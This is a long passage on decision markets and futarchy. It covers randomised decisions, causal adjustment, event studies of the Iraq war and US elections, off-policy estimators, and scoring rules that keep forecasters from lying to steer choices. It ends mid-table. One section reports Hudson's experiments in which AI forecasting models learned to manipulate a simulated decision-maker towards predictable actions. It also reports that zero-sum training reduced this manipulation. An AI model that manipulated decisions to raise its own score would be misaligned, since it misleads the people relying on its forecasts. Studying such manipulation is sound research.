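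The other cost is idle capital. Suppose A trades at 60 cents, the council will decide in a month, and the result will come a year later. A trader who thinks the contract is worth 70 cents expects to gain only 0.25 cents, because there is a 2.5% chance that the die shows 20 and the coin picks A, and otherwise her bet doesn't count. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, locking up 60 cents for a month costs her 0.2 cents, and the small chance of waiting another year adds 0.06. She would lose money by correcting the ten-cent error, so she doesn't trade. An error that large can change the council's ranking of many pairs of schemes.

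A reader of *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a post that defends this kind of randomisation, proposed a way to reuse the capital. In our example, the city would run 20 markets at once, on 20 different decisions, and announce that exactly one, drawn at random, will count. Each market still has a 5% chance of counting, but because only one can, the same 60 cents can back a bet in all 20. If our trader finds a ten-cent error in each market, she now expects to gain 5 cents, since one market is certain to count and the coin picks her scheme half the time. Her capital costs 1.4 cents. The smallest error worth correcting falls from 10.4 cents to 2.8, the same as in an ordinary market where A has an even chance.

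This requires 20 decisions that are due at about the same time and an exchange that lets traders use the same stake for many bets. A trader who knows about only one junction gains nothing from reusing her stake, unless she can lend it to people who know about the others. Dynomight had already suggested something similar for research. A funder would collect 100 proposals for expensive randomised trials, open a market on the result of each, fund five at random and refund the bets on the other 95. The prices in those 95 markets would then help the funder pick another ten trials to fund.

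The post considers a much smaller share, with bets counting only 0.1% of the time. An organiser who wants informed traders often has to put in money for them to win. A $10,000 prize that they can win only once in 1,000 markets is worth $10 on average, too little for anyone at a trading firm to spend an hour on. The post proposes offering $10 million instead, which the organiser gets back 999 times out of 1,000, and paying an insurer about $10,010 to cover the rare loss. Some readers objected that someone still has to hold the money while the market is open, and that traders would want more than a proportionate reward for such a small chance of winning. An insurer with many clients could probably offer the cover cheaply, because its payouts would be predictable. But the insurance doesn't cover the traders' own stakes, which stay idle unless traders can use the same money in several markets.

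Hanson prefers randomly rejecting proposals to randomly accepting them, because cancelling a planned change usually does less harm than making one that had been rejected. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept, and he expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the grant example suggests that they would. If A is the change, B is the default, and the council randomly reverses 5% of its decisions to adopt A, the forecast for B rises only from 45% to 45.7% when all bets count.

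A separate contract on B that counts only when a choice of A is randomly reversed gives a much better estimate. The council had the grant in 80% of the cases where it chose A, so this contract trades at 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40, or 60 cents. That matches the price of A, and the comparison correctly shows no effect. The estimate applies only to cases like those where the council chose A, and it can't show whether the council was right to reject A in the others.

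Such schemes don't work for some actions. One reader of the post wanted to know who would win if Apple sued him, but he can't make Apple decide by rolling a die. An organiser also can't randomise whether an action succeeds. For example, the council can flip a coin to decide whether to vote for A, but it can't randomise whether the contractor finishes on time. Residents may also cooperate less with a project chosen by coin flip than with one the council chose on its merits. If so, the price would reflect the results of a randomly chosen project, which would differ slightly from those of a project chosen on its merits.

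If nobody will accept a random decision, a close vote can serve as a substitute. Dynomight credits Hanson with the idea of a market on war under each presidential candidate, with bets that count only if the vote is nearly even, so that luck decides the winner. Similarly, the council could use bets that count only if A passes or fails by one vote. But the closeness of the vote can itself affect the outcome. If one candidate tends to dispute elections, a narrow defeat might cause riots and tempt foreign enemies, while a clear defeat would not, so the market would overstate the usual risk of war under his opponent.

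### Timing, insiders and the option to wait

A council that won't randomise can at least keep news from arriving between the forecasts and the vote by announcing when it will decide and voting as soon as the forecasts close. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends measuring prices over a short period known in advance, and paying more for information just before that period so that news comes out before the measuring starts. The organisers of the trial described in *AI Safety Research Futarchy* planned to close their markets and choose the research projects on the same announced day.

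All this assumes that the council will keep to its date and learn nothing in the meantime. Keeping to the date may mean voting on Tuesday when useful news is due on Wednesday. A price taken over one hour may also be based on very few trades. The timing also doesn't address forecasters' private information, such as the two inspectors' test results in the previous section.

Allowing insiders to trade addresses the problem of private information inside the council. Suppose an official has learned that the city will get the grant, while A still trades at 60 cents and B at 45. With the grant, either contract is worth 65 cents if the council picks that option. The council has an 80% chance of picking A, so a contract on A gives her an 80% chance of gaining 5 cents, while a contract on B gives her a 20% chance of gaining 20. Her expected profit is 4 cents on each, so she has reason to buy both,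 which pushes both prices towards 65.

This works only if she has enough money to move the prices and cares more about the profit than about which scheme wins. It also drives away some other traders. People who live near the junctions may know a lot about them, but they won't bet for long against someone who has read the council's letters. Many people also regard insider trading as cheating. Ryan Bourne, interviewing Hanson for the Cato Institute, mentioned that insider trading on prediction markets was already annoying lawmakers. The council can avoid most of these problems by publishing what it knows, which Hanson also recommended in 2006. But it can't publish everything, such as a contractor's confidential bid, and whatever it keeps secret will still cause some bias.

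Sometimes the council doesn't know when it will want to decide. Hanson's answer, as with the coins, is to offer "A, B or wait" at every step. Suppose that in January A has a 55% chance of cutting injuries and B has 50%. In April an engineers' report will either clear A's drainage plan, which raises its chance to 75%, or find a fault, which lowers it to 35%. The two results are equally likely. If the council waits, it will build A after a good report and B after a bad one, so waiting has a chance of

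0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%.

Delay usually does some harm, and forecasters will account for it if all three contracts depend on the same outcome over the same dates, such as the injury count for 2029. If starting in April lowers every chance by four points, waiting still gives a 58.5% chance, which is better than building A now.

The price of waiting depends on how much traders trust the later rounds. If they suspect that the council will ignore the report, they will bid less for waiting. Each step also needs three contracts, so ten weekly steps need 30, and with a small group of forecasters, each contract will have few traders. Private information that traders hold in the last round can still distort the choice between A and B.

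### Adjusting for known common causes

If everyone agrees that the grant is the problem, the council can ask about it directly. It collects four forecasts, one for each scheme with and without the grant, and a fifth for the grant itself. Writing *g* for the grant, the adjustment is

P(Y | do(A)) = P(Y | A, *g*) P(*g*) + P(Y | A, no *g*) P(no *g*).

For A, this gives 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 52.5%. The ordinary forecast for A averages the same two numbers but weights the grant at 80%, because it counts only the cases where the council picks A. The adjusted forecast uses the grant's overall chance of 50%. Huitfeldt's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same adjustment for the fate of Kim Jong Un and gets the correct 2/7 for both candidates.

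Huitfeldt doubted that this would work in practice. Each yes-or-no cause doubles the number of combinations, so ten causes would need 1,024 forecasts for each scheme, most of them about situations that will never happen. A commenter who works on causal inference replied that far fewer may be enough when most of the causes aren't directly related to each other. Forecasters may also disagree about what the causes are, or discover a new one after the market has opened. Even if the grant is the only cause, the council picks B with the grant in only 10% of cases, so people have little reason to work on that forecast.

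The adjustment fails if the list of common causes is incomplete or includes something the scheme itself changes. Suppose the council asks for the chance of fewer injuries under A and under B at the same traffic speed. If A prevents injuries mainly by slowing traffic, holding speed constant hides most of its benefit. Dynomight dislikes the approach for these reasons, and it is hard to recommend for anything with more than two or three well-understood causes.

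### Reading an effect from a change in the forecast

Forecasts that nobody made conditional can also reveal an effect, if they move when the action becomes more likely. Suppose forecasters think there is a 40% chance that the council will adopt A, and a 30% chance that injuries will fall. The council adopts A, and the second forecast rises to 36%. The earlier 30% was already an average of the two possible futures:

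30% = 0.4 × 36% + 0.6 × (chance without A).

The chance without A must therefore be 26%, and A raises it by ten points. The forecast moved by only six because traders had half expected the decision. In general, if the action had probability π beforehand,

effect = (forecast after − forecast before) / (1 − π).

The result is very sensitive to π. Had the council's decision been 70% likely, the same six-point rise would imply an effect of 20 points. Before prediction markets, researchers who studied share prices in this way had to guess π and choose how long a period to examine. In *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) tried 27 reasonable combinations of π and period for the 2004 US presidential election. The estimated effect of Bush's victory on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ranged from a fall of 7.5% to a rise of 12.8%.

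A prediction market on the election gives the change in the probability of a Bush victory, so we don't have to guess it. Leaked exit polls on the afternoon of election day cut Bush's chances by about 30 points, and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.7%. That evening his chances rose by 65 points and the index rose by 1.3%. Neither event settled the election, so we divide the change in the index by the change in the probability instead of by 1 − π, which gives 2.3% for the afternoon and 2.0% for the evening. The average estimate across all the half-hour periods of that day and night was that a Bush victory raised share prices by 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

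The best-known study of this kind, *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003), examined a policy before it was carried out. It used a contract on TradeSports that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date. Leigh and his colleagues treated the contract's price as the probability of war, and compared its movements between September 2002 and February 2003 with those of oil and share prices. People had traded only about $163,000 in the three main contracts, but the price of the June contract closely followed a journalist's published odds of an invasion (a correlation of 0.88), and he hadn't known that anyone was betting on it.

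When the probability of war rose by ten percentage points, the price of oil rose by about $1 a barrel, so war would raise it by about $10. By early February the market probability of war was 75% and oil cost $35, which implies $27.50 without a war and $37.50 with one. Prices for later delivery suggested that the effect would disappear within about a year and a half. The same ten-point rise lowered the S&P 500 by about 1.5%, so traders apparently expected war to reduce share values by about 15%.

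The oil estimate depends somewhat on the method. Day-to-day changes gave only $5.38, but the contract's price seems to have adjusted to news more slowly than oil prices did. Including the contract's price over the next two trading days raised the estimate to $10.01, and changes over 5 to 20 days gave between $10.49 and $13.09. A strike in Venezuela was also disrupting oil supplies that winter, so Leigh and colleagues controlled for it using the yield on the Venezuelan state oil company's bonds.

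They couldn't control for everything that the news about Iraq implied. A report that made war more likely might also have made the whole region look more dangerous, with or without an invasion, and the $10 would include the effect of that perceived danger. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009), in *Using Markets to Inform Policy*, report that the relationships continued to hold after the period they had studied, so the pattern wasn't a coincidence of five months of data. But the war's immediate consequences were better than traders had expected, and the industries that had suffered most from war news recovered.

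The method did worse in a later election. *The "Standard Error" of Event Studies* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2018) reports that share prices moved during four separate periods before the 2016 vote as if a surprise Trump victory would cut the S&P 500 by 11%. When he won, the index began to fall, but by the end of the next day it had more than recovered. Traders seem to have changed their minds about what his victory meant. Movements in a forecast measure what forecasters believe about an effect at that moment, so even four consistent measurements can all be wrong in the same way.

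For the council, the greatest danger is that announcing a decision also reveals other information. In the grant example, the council adopts A half the time overall, and the forecast before the vote is 52.5%. After a vote for A, it rises to 60% because forecasters conclude that the city probably has the grant. The formula gives 7.5 / 0.5, or 15 points, the same false gap as in the conditional forecasts. The most useful forecast movements are therefore those that occur when the chance of adoption changes for reasons unrelated to road injuries. For example, if a councillor who supports A misses her flight and can't vote, the forecast for injuries should change only because of A's expected effect on them.

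Such movements are often too small to measure well. If the councillor's absence cuts the chance of adoption by five points and the injury forecast falls by one point, adoption's effect seems to be 20 points, but an error of half a point in the forecast changes that estimate by ten points. The estimates also become harder to interpret if the council acts on them. Leigh and colleagues noted that if policymakers began to use such analyses, market prices would start to reflect the expected response, a problem they said they would be lucky to have.

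### Judging a decision rule that nobody used

Once a council has a few years of resolved questions, it can ask whether a different way of choosing would have worked better. Suppose it used to choose schemes by lottery, with odds that depended on the engineers' ratings, and recorded the odds. It now wants to know how often injuries would have fallen if it had always built the scheme with the higher forecast. It can't look up the answer, because it often built the other scheme.

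Inverse-probability weighting uses only the decisions in which the old lottery happened to agree with the new rule. If the lottery had a 20% chance of producing that choice, it produced it in about one in five such decisions, so the council counts the result five times to stand in for the ones it didn't see. With *n* past decisions, the estimated success rate of the new rule is

(1/*n*) Σ *mᵢyᵢ* / *pᵢ*.

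Here *mᵢ* is 1 if decision *i* matched the new rule and 0 otherwise, *yᵢ* is 1 if injuries fell and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the lottery's chance of making the choice it made. A matching decision occurs with probability *pᵢ* and the formula gives it a weight of 1/*pᵢ*, so every decision gets an average weight of one.

The doubly robust estimator also uses the forecasts that people made at the time. It starts with *fᵢ*, the forecast for the scheme that the new rule would have built, and corrects it with the forecast's error wherever the council actually built that scheme:

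(1/*n*) Σ [*fᵢ* + *mᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*) / *pᵢ*].

Here are five decisions with both calculations:

| New rule's choice | Its forecast | Council built | Chance of that | Injuries fell | Weighted outcome | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | A | 80% | Yes | 1.25 | 0.70 + 0.30 / 0.8 = 1.075 |
| A | 60% | B | 20% | Yes | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | B | 50% | No | 0 | 0.40 − 0.40 / 0.5 = −0.40 |
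| B | 50% | A | 50% | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 80% | A | 50% | Yes | 2.00 | 0.80 + 0.20 / 0.5 = 1.20 |
| Average | 60% | | | | 65% | 59.5% |

Individual entries can be above 1 or below 0, and only their average is meaningful. With so few decisions, even the average can be absurd. If the lottery had given the last choice a 10% chance instead of 50%, its weight would be 10, and the new rule would have an estimated success rate of 225%. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of by *n* lowers this to 85% but adds a small bias. The doubly robust estimate would be 91.5%. It changes less because it applies the large weight only to the forecast's error of 0.2, while the first method applies it to the whole outcome.

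The name refers to its two chances of being right. If the recorded odds are correct, the weighted errors cancel any bias in the forecasts. If the forecasts are correct on average, the errors average out to zero, even if the recorded odds are wrong. When both are wrong, the bias on each decision is the forecast's bias multiplied by (1 − true chance / recorded chance). Suppose a forecast of 70% should have been 60%, and the council recorded a 40% chance of making a choice when the true chance was 50%. The bias is 10 × (1 − 50/40), so the estimate is 2.5 points too low. Inverse-probability weighting with the same wrong odds would give 75%, which is 15 points too high.

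These guarantees depend on using forecasts made before the results came in, which is a good reason to store every forecast with its date. They also depend on which factors the odds take into account. Most councils don't hold lotteries, so an analyst has to estimate the odds from past decisions. In the grant example, she might notice that the council chose A half the time and enter 50% for every year. The forecast for A was 60%, and injuries fell in 60% of the cases where the council built A, so the errors average zero and the doubly robust estimate stays at 60%. If she knows about the grant, she enters 80% for years with it and 20% for years without it. When the council built A, injuries fell five points more often than forecast in years with the grant and 20 points less often in years without it. Weighting by these odds counts both kinds of year equally, so the correction is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5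 × 20, or −7.5 points, and the estimate is the correct 52.5%. No method can make this correction without a record of which years had the grant.

Neither estimator is reliable when the new rule would choose an action that the council never tried in similar cases. Suppose 40 of 100 past decisions were about roads near schools, where the council always built A, and the new rule would build B there and A elsewhere. On the other 60 roads, the weighted results show a 50% success rate for A. Inverse-probability weighting has no matching decisions to use near schools, so its estimate is 30%, as if B would have failed at every school. The doubly robust estimator uses the forecasts there instead. If those gave B a 60% chance of success, the estimate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 60%, or 54%. That looks reasonable, but for two-fifths of the roads it relies on forecasts that nobody has checked. The past decisions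 alone show only that the new rule's success rate is between 30% and 70%.

The only way to fix this is to give every action some chance of being taken, which is called full support. The 5% lottery does this, but it produces useful data slowly. Near schools, it gives the less favoured scheme, B, a 2.5% chance each time, so 40 decisions would produce about one case of B, with a weight of 40. A thousand such decisions would produce about 25 cases, and the estimate of B's success rate would still have a standard error of around ten percentage points.

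## Paying forecasters when only one action is tried

Proper scoring rules reward honesty as long as someone settles every question. When forecasts guide a choice, nobody settles the questions about the rejected options, so a forecaster can sometimes earn more by lying about those options.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash et al., 2011) gives the example of a project manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants the project finished on time. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved B's forecast. If she instead reports 70% for A but pretends that B is incompetent and pushes his forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting A's forecast.

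Suppose forecasters take turns replacing the current forecasts with their own. The manager pays each of them $10,000 times the amount by which they lower the Brier score for the developer she hires, and charges them at the same rate if they raise it. Hanson devised this format, called a market scoring rule. The manager's total bill depends only on the first and last forecasts, because the payments in between cancel. Someone who moves a forecast from *f* to their true belief *q* expects to lower the Brier score by (*f* − *q*)². An expert who moves A from 60% to her true belief of 70% therefore expects to earn 0.1² × $10,000, or $100, but only if the manager hires A. If the expert also lies by moving B from 80% to 65%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert can expect her $100.

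The lie is safest just before the market closes, when others have little time to correct it. If someone who believes the 80% trades after the liar, he can restore B's forecast, so that the manager hires B. That trader then expects to earn 0.15² × $10,000, or $225, and the liar expects to lose the same amount.

An expert can even profit by steering the decision towards an option that she thinks others have overrated. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she reports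 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she can profit from having lowered its forecast.

### Why a different formula doesn't help

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can fix this while the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. According to Chen and colleagues, the result applies to markets in which each forecaster revises the previous forecast. The developer example shows why. Any useful formula must pay the expert something for correcting A's forecast if the manager hires A, but it can't pay her for leaving B's forecast alone if the manager hires B, because she has added nothing to it. So she prefers A to get the job, and she can use her forecast for B to bring that about at no cost.

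A lone forecaster has a different reason to lie, because some actions have outcomes that are easier to predict than others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. With the logarithmic score (lower is better), an honest forecaster expects to score 0.69, because the decision-maker picks the first action and its result is a coin toss. If she claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, and she expects to score 0.56 because its outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm showed that this problem affects every scoring formula that treats success and failure symmetrically.

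### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by changing both the decision and the payment. The manager uses a lottery that usually picks the developer who is forecast to do better but gives each developer some chance. She then divides the ordinary payment by the probability that the chosen developer had of being picked. A payment formula that accounts for these probabilities is called a decision scoring rule.

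The proof that honesty is optimal takes one line. Let *dₐ* be the final probability that the manager takes action *a*, and let *Eₐ* be the ordinary payment that an expert expects for her forecast on *a* if the manager takes it. Her expected payment is

Σ *dₐ* × (*Eₐ* / *dₐ*) = Σ *Eₐ*.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by influencing them. She expects the same total as if the manager could hire every developer and score every forecast. Because the ordinary score is proper, an honest forecast for each developer maximizes each *Eₐ*, and therefore the total.

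Suppose the manager gives the developer with the better forecast a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance. The expert's expected payments are:

| Forecast for B | Ordinary payment | Payment divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | $5 | $100 |
| 65% (a lie) | $84 | −$125 |

The lottery alone doesn't stop the expert from lying. With ordinary payments, she risks little by giving a false forecast for B, because the manager will check it only 5% of the time. Dividing the payment for that check by its 5% probability makes it 20 times as large, so the false forecast costs her the full $225 on average.

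When she makes her forecast, she doesn't need to know the final probabilities, which later forecasters may change. She only has to trust that every option will have some chance of being tried (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021, *Securities Based Decision Markets*). But the proof assumes that she considers one forecast at a time. If she can forecast again later, she might first mislead the others and then earn money by correcting them. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness.

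### Why every action needs some chance

Chen and colleagues prove that unless every action has some chance of being tried (full support), no payment formula can make honest forecasting the single best policy, even if the formula uses the actions' probabilities.

Suppose the final forecasts leave A with no chance of getting the job. Two experts agree about B, but one thinks A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and the other thinks 40%. Nobody will see how A would have done, so any given report earns both experts the same expected payment. If reporting 70% were the single best choice for the first expert, it would also be the single best choice for the second, who would have to lie to maximize their expected payment.

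The probabilities in the formula must also match the real chances of each choice. If the manager announces a 5% chance for A but redraws half the time when A comes up, A's real chance is about 2.5%. The forecast for A then gets about half the weight it should, and experts again have a reason to favour one developer over the other.

### What honesty costs

The lottery sometimes picks the worse option, as do the random draws that provide causal estimates. In the developer example, hiring A 5% of the time lowers the chance of finishing on time only slightly, from 80% to 79.5%.

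The manager could reduce the chance of a bad choice by giving the worse option a smaller probability, but then the payments become enormous. Suppose both forecasts start at 50%, and forecasters correctly move one of them to 100%. The Brier score falls by 0.25, so the ordinary payment would be $2,500. The manager owes much more if the option was unlikely to come up:

| Chance of the action | Multiplier | Largest total payment |
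|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $5,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $2.5 million |

The payments have no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. The average bill doesn't change, because rare payments are larger in exact proportion to their rarity. The manager could protect herself by scaling all the payments down, but then the expert who corrects A's forecast would expect a few dollars instead of $100 and might not bother.

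Forecasters take a large risk too. If the expert honestly raises the forecast for A from 60% to 70%, there is a 5% chance that the manager hires A. If A finishes on time, the expert receives $14,000, but if A is late, she owes $26,000. She faces a 1.5% chance of that loss for an average gain of $100. The proof assumes that she is risk neutral, and few people would be at these stakes. The organiser would also need some way to collect the $26,000.

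Chen and colleagues describe how to choose the probabilities to fit a budget. For each developer, the manager divides the largest ordinary payment she could owe by her budget, which gives the smallest probability that keeps the payment within budget. Suppose the forecasts started at 50% and ended at 70% for A and 80% for B. The largest ordinary payments are $1,600 and $2,100, so with a budget of $20,000, A needs at least an 8% chance and B at least 10.5%. The manager gives the remaining 81.5% to B, for a total of 92%. With a budget below $3,700, she can't afford any lottery. If a developer's forecast hadn't moved, this calculation would allow a probability of zero, so she would still have to give that developer a small chance.

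The hardest part may be convincing people that the decision maker will follow the lottery's result. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who would risk hiring the slower developer, and say "this is simply not credible behavior". A public draw with witnesses or a contract that binds the manager to the result might help. But a council would still be uncomfortable explaining to residents that it chose the worse scheme by lot.

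### Contracts that limit the traders' losses

Traders who are used to buying contracts may find score-based payments unfamiliar, and they may not want to risk owing money later. Wang and Pfeiffer therefore turn decision scoring rules into contracts. If the manager hires A and he finishes on time, a contract on that outcome pays $1 divided by the probability that the manager would hire A. Otherwise it pays nothing. If that probability is 5%, the payout is $20, so a trader who believes A has a 70% chance of finishing on time if hired values the contract at 0.05 × 0.7 × $20, or 70 cents. Unlike Hanson's conditional contracts, it gives no refund if the manager hires B.

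The trader can't lose more than she paid, but now the manager takes the larger risk. If traders buy 10,000 of these contracts for about $7,000, the manager could owe them $200,000. She can't predict her worst possible loss, because she doesn't know how many contracts people will buy. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on the risk of an unlikely action coming up, which would make the manager's worst loss predictable again. The lottery would still be necessary, and because its final probabilities depend on the final forecasts, a trader may not know when she buys a contract how much it will pay.

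### Paying one expert for a recommendation

A decision-maker who wants only the best choice, not a tested forecast for every option, can rely on one expert instead of using the lottery. Suppose the manager promises the expert $1,000 if the project finishes on time. The expert expects $800 from recommending B and $700 from recommending A, so she recommends B. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied such arrangements in 2020. Hudson describes their approach as letting the expert choose the action and paying her in proportion to the value of the result.

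The manager can also get an honest probability for the recommended option. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) restates a formula of Othman and Sandholm's that does this. It amounts to a bonus for success minus the Brier score. If the bonus is $1,000 and the Brier score is multiplied by $1,000, an honest expert expects $800 − $160 = $640 from recommending B and $700 − $210 = $490 from recommending A. In general she expects $1,000 × *p*², where *p* is the recommended option's chance of success, so she always prefers to recommend the option more likely to succeed. The formula avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result for lone forecasters because the bonus treats success and failure differently.

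The bonus doesn't work for a group that revises a shared forecast. Each forecaster in such a market receives her own score minus the previous forecaster's. Both scores contain the same bonus if the project succeeds, so the bonus cancels and only the difference in Brier scores remains. The expert in the developer example would have the same reason as before to understate B's chances. In a later paper, Wang and Pfeiffer call it an open question how to reward several advisers who might disagree.

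This method also pays the expert largely for luck. She expects $490 even if she recommends the worse developer, so only $150 of her expected $640 depends on choosing well. She has no reason to be careful about her forecast for A beyond keeping it below B's. A bonus in proportion to value also requires the decision-maker to say what each result is worth, so the council would have to decide how bad an injury is compared with an hour of delay before hiring its expert.

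### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes paying each forecaster according to her own score minus the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the manager towards an option that is easy to predict, everyone's score improves, so she gains nothing relative to the others.

The main theorem assumes at least two forecasters who all know the true probabilities. The manager takes the most favourable forecast anyone gives for each option, then picks the option whose forecast is best. In every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report), the manager picks the best option and every forecaster reports that option's probabilities honestly.

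Suppose two forecasters, Dora and Evan, both know that the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B. Either can guarantee a payoff of zero by copying the other's report, and one's gain is the other's loss, so in equilibrium both must expect zero. If Dora claims 90% for A to get A the job, Evan can report 70%. The manager uses the more favourable forecast, so she still hires A, and Evan expects to beat Dora's Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04. If both put B at 65%, either one can switch to 80%, which gets B the job and gives an expected lead of 0.0225 over the other. Neither lie can therefore be part of an equilibrium.

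Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must be zero-sum. The manager doesn't need a lottery to pick the best option. If she also wants to reward honest forecasts about some of the other options, she can choose at random among those she would be willing to take and leave out the terrible ones. Chen and colleagues' method would require her to give every option some chance, including the terrible ones.

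The assumption that everyone knows the truth is a serious limitation. Suppose Dora still believes 70% for A, but Evan believes 50%, and both put B at 80%. If Dora is honest, the manager hires B, and neither gains. If she claims 81% for A, the manager hires A. By her own estimate, her forecast is then 11 points too high and Evan's is 20 points too low, so she expects to beat him by 0.04 − 0.0121, or about 0.028. An organiser usually asks several people because they know different things, and the theorem does not cover that case. Forecasters also have little reason to do research if everyone will learn the same facts, because they will all earn zero. The organiser can add a fixed fee, but forecasters would earn it even if they did no research.

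The assumption is more plausible for AI forecasters, which are Hudson's main interest, because two copies of one model can have the same information. Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose actions with more favorable forecasts. Hudson let the forecasting models learn from how their forecasts affected the decision, so that they could discover how to manipulate it.

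Models trained on an ordinary score steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions, so they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved across all the actions and the decision-maker's results kept getting better. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model reduced the manipulation further and faster than only removing the reward for it. This is good evidence that the incentive works as intended when forecasters have nearly the same information. Hudson suggests studying real-world data and forecasters with different information next.

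### Forecasting something that everyone can check

The organiser could avoid the problem of untried actions by scoring forecasts of something she will see whatever she decides. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, use a private signal that the decision-maker already has. For example, the manager might have given one developer a short test and kept the name and result secret. Experts forecast how each developer would do on the test, and she scores only the forecasts for the one she tested. She can pay the experts immediately and then hire whomever she likes, so they can't earn more by influencing her choice.

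A noisy test weakens the reward for accuracy. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the signal is favourable with probability 2/3 for an action that would succeed and 1/3 for one that would fail. If a developer has a chance *p* of finishing on time, the chance of a good test is therefore

(2/3) × *p* + (1/3) × (1 − *p*) = 1/3 + *p*/3.

Changing *p* from 60% to 70% moves the forecast of the test from 53.3% to 56.7%. The expected improvement in the Brier score is a ninth of what it would be for the real outcome, so the $100 correction is worth about $11, even if the manager will definitely test A. She would have to pay nine times as much to provide the same incentive. To choose an action from the forecasts, she also has to know how test results relate to success, or learn it from past cases.

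The test must give the manager some information about each developer's chances, and its errors must be independent of the experts' errors. If everyone knows that the tester is biased against developers without a degree, the experts will forecast the bias too. The experts also mustn't learn the test result in advance. When the manager has no signal of her own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest using one adviser's signal and giving that adviser a share of the profit. Another option is to ask two experts separately and reward them for agreeing, with a correction so that they can't earn the reward by always giving the same answer. Both methods fail if the participants collude.

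The simulated forecasters learned by trial and error. After about 5 million rounds, a three-agent system made decisions as good as those of a statistical model that had all the information. But the simulated signals were designed to meet the method's assumptions, and nobody has shown how human forecasters would behave.

### Forecasters who care about the decision

All these methods assume that forecasters care only about their payments. A resident who wants scheme A outside her house, or a contractor who expects to build it, has other reasons to lie. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between the park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain, but he is related to the hall's owner.

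Suppose the mayor will book the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, and that a booking is worth $200 to the forecaster. He thinks the chance is 30%. If the mayor pays him by the Brier score, scaled to $1,000, then saying 40% costs him 0.1² × $1,000, or $10, and gains him $200. Boutilier's compensation rule subtracts his benefit from his payment:

payment = proper score − the forecaster's benefit from the decision.

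The mayor deducts $200 from the forecaster's payment whenever she books the hall. His total gain is then just the proper score, so lying leaves him $10 worse off. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

The forecaster may refuse to take part. If he expects the mayor to book the hall without his advice, he can stay silent and still get his $200, so she has to offer him at least as much for an honest forecast. In the worst case, she must cover the whole difference between what his favourite decision is worth to him and what her actual decision is worth to him. Boutilier advises using experts who share the decision-maker's goals or have only a small stake in the result. An employer may also be able to require a forecast.

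The deduction is correct only if the mayor knows what each decision is worth to the forecaster. If she knows each value only to within a range of width δ, he can gain at most 2δ by lying, or at most δ if she always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. For example, if the booking is worth $250 to him and she deducts $200, he still gains $50 when she books the hall. He would exaggerate the chance of rain by up to 22 percentage points to get it, because exaggerating by that much lowers his expected payment from the score by 0.22² × $1,000, or about $50. If the score were scaled to $10,000, he would exaggerate by at most seven points. Such a lie changes the decision only when his true belief is close to 40%, where the two venues are almost equally good for the mayor.

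Boutilier's rule relies on an outcome that can be seen whichever action is taken, as everyone can see whether it rained whichever venue the mayor chose, so it doesn't solve the problem of the untried action by itself. For the developers, the manager could divide the proper score by the probability of the action and then subtract the expert's benefit, and the proof above would still work. But she would have to choose by lottery and know every expert's interests. Boutilier also finds that when a group of experts revises a shared forecast, each may need a subsidy, because each may prefer the decision that the previous forecast would have led to.

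The rule is impractical when a forecaster has a large stake in the decision. If scheme A is worth $2 million to a contractor, the council would have to charge him $2 million when it chose A, or pay him that much when it didn't. It would do better to leave him off the panel. The operator of an anonymous public market can't exclude him or find out his stake. A later section covers what happens when such people trade.

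The methods differ mainly in what the organiser has to know and who takes the risk:

| Mechanism | Main assumptions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
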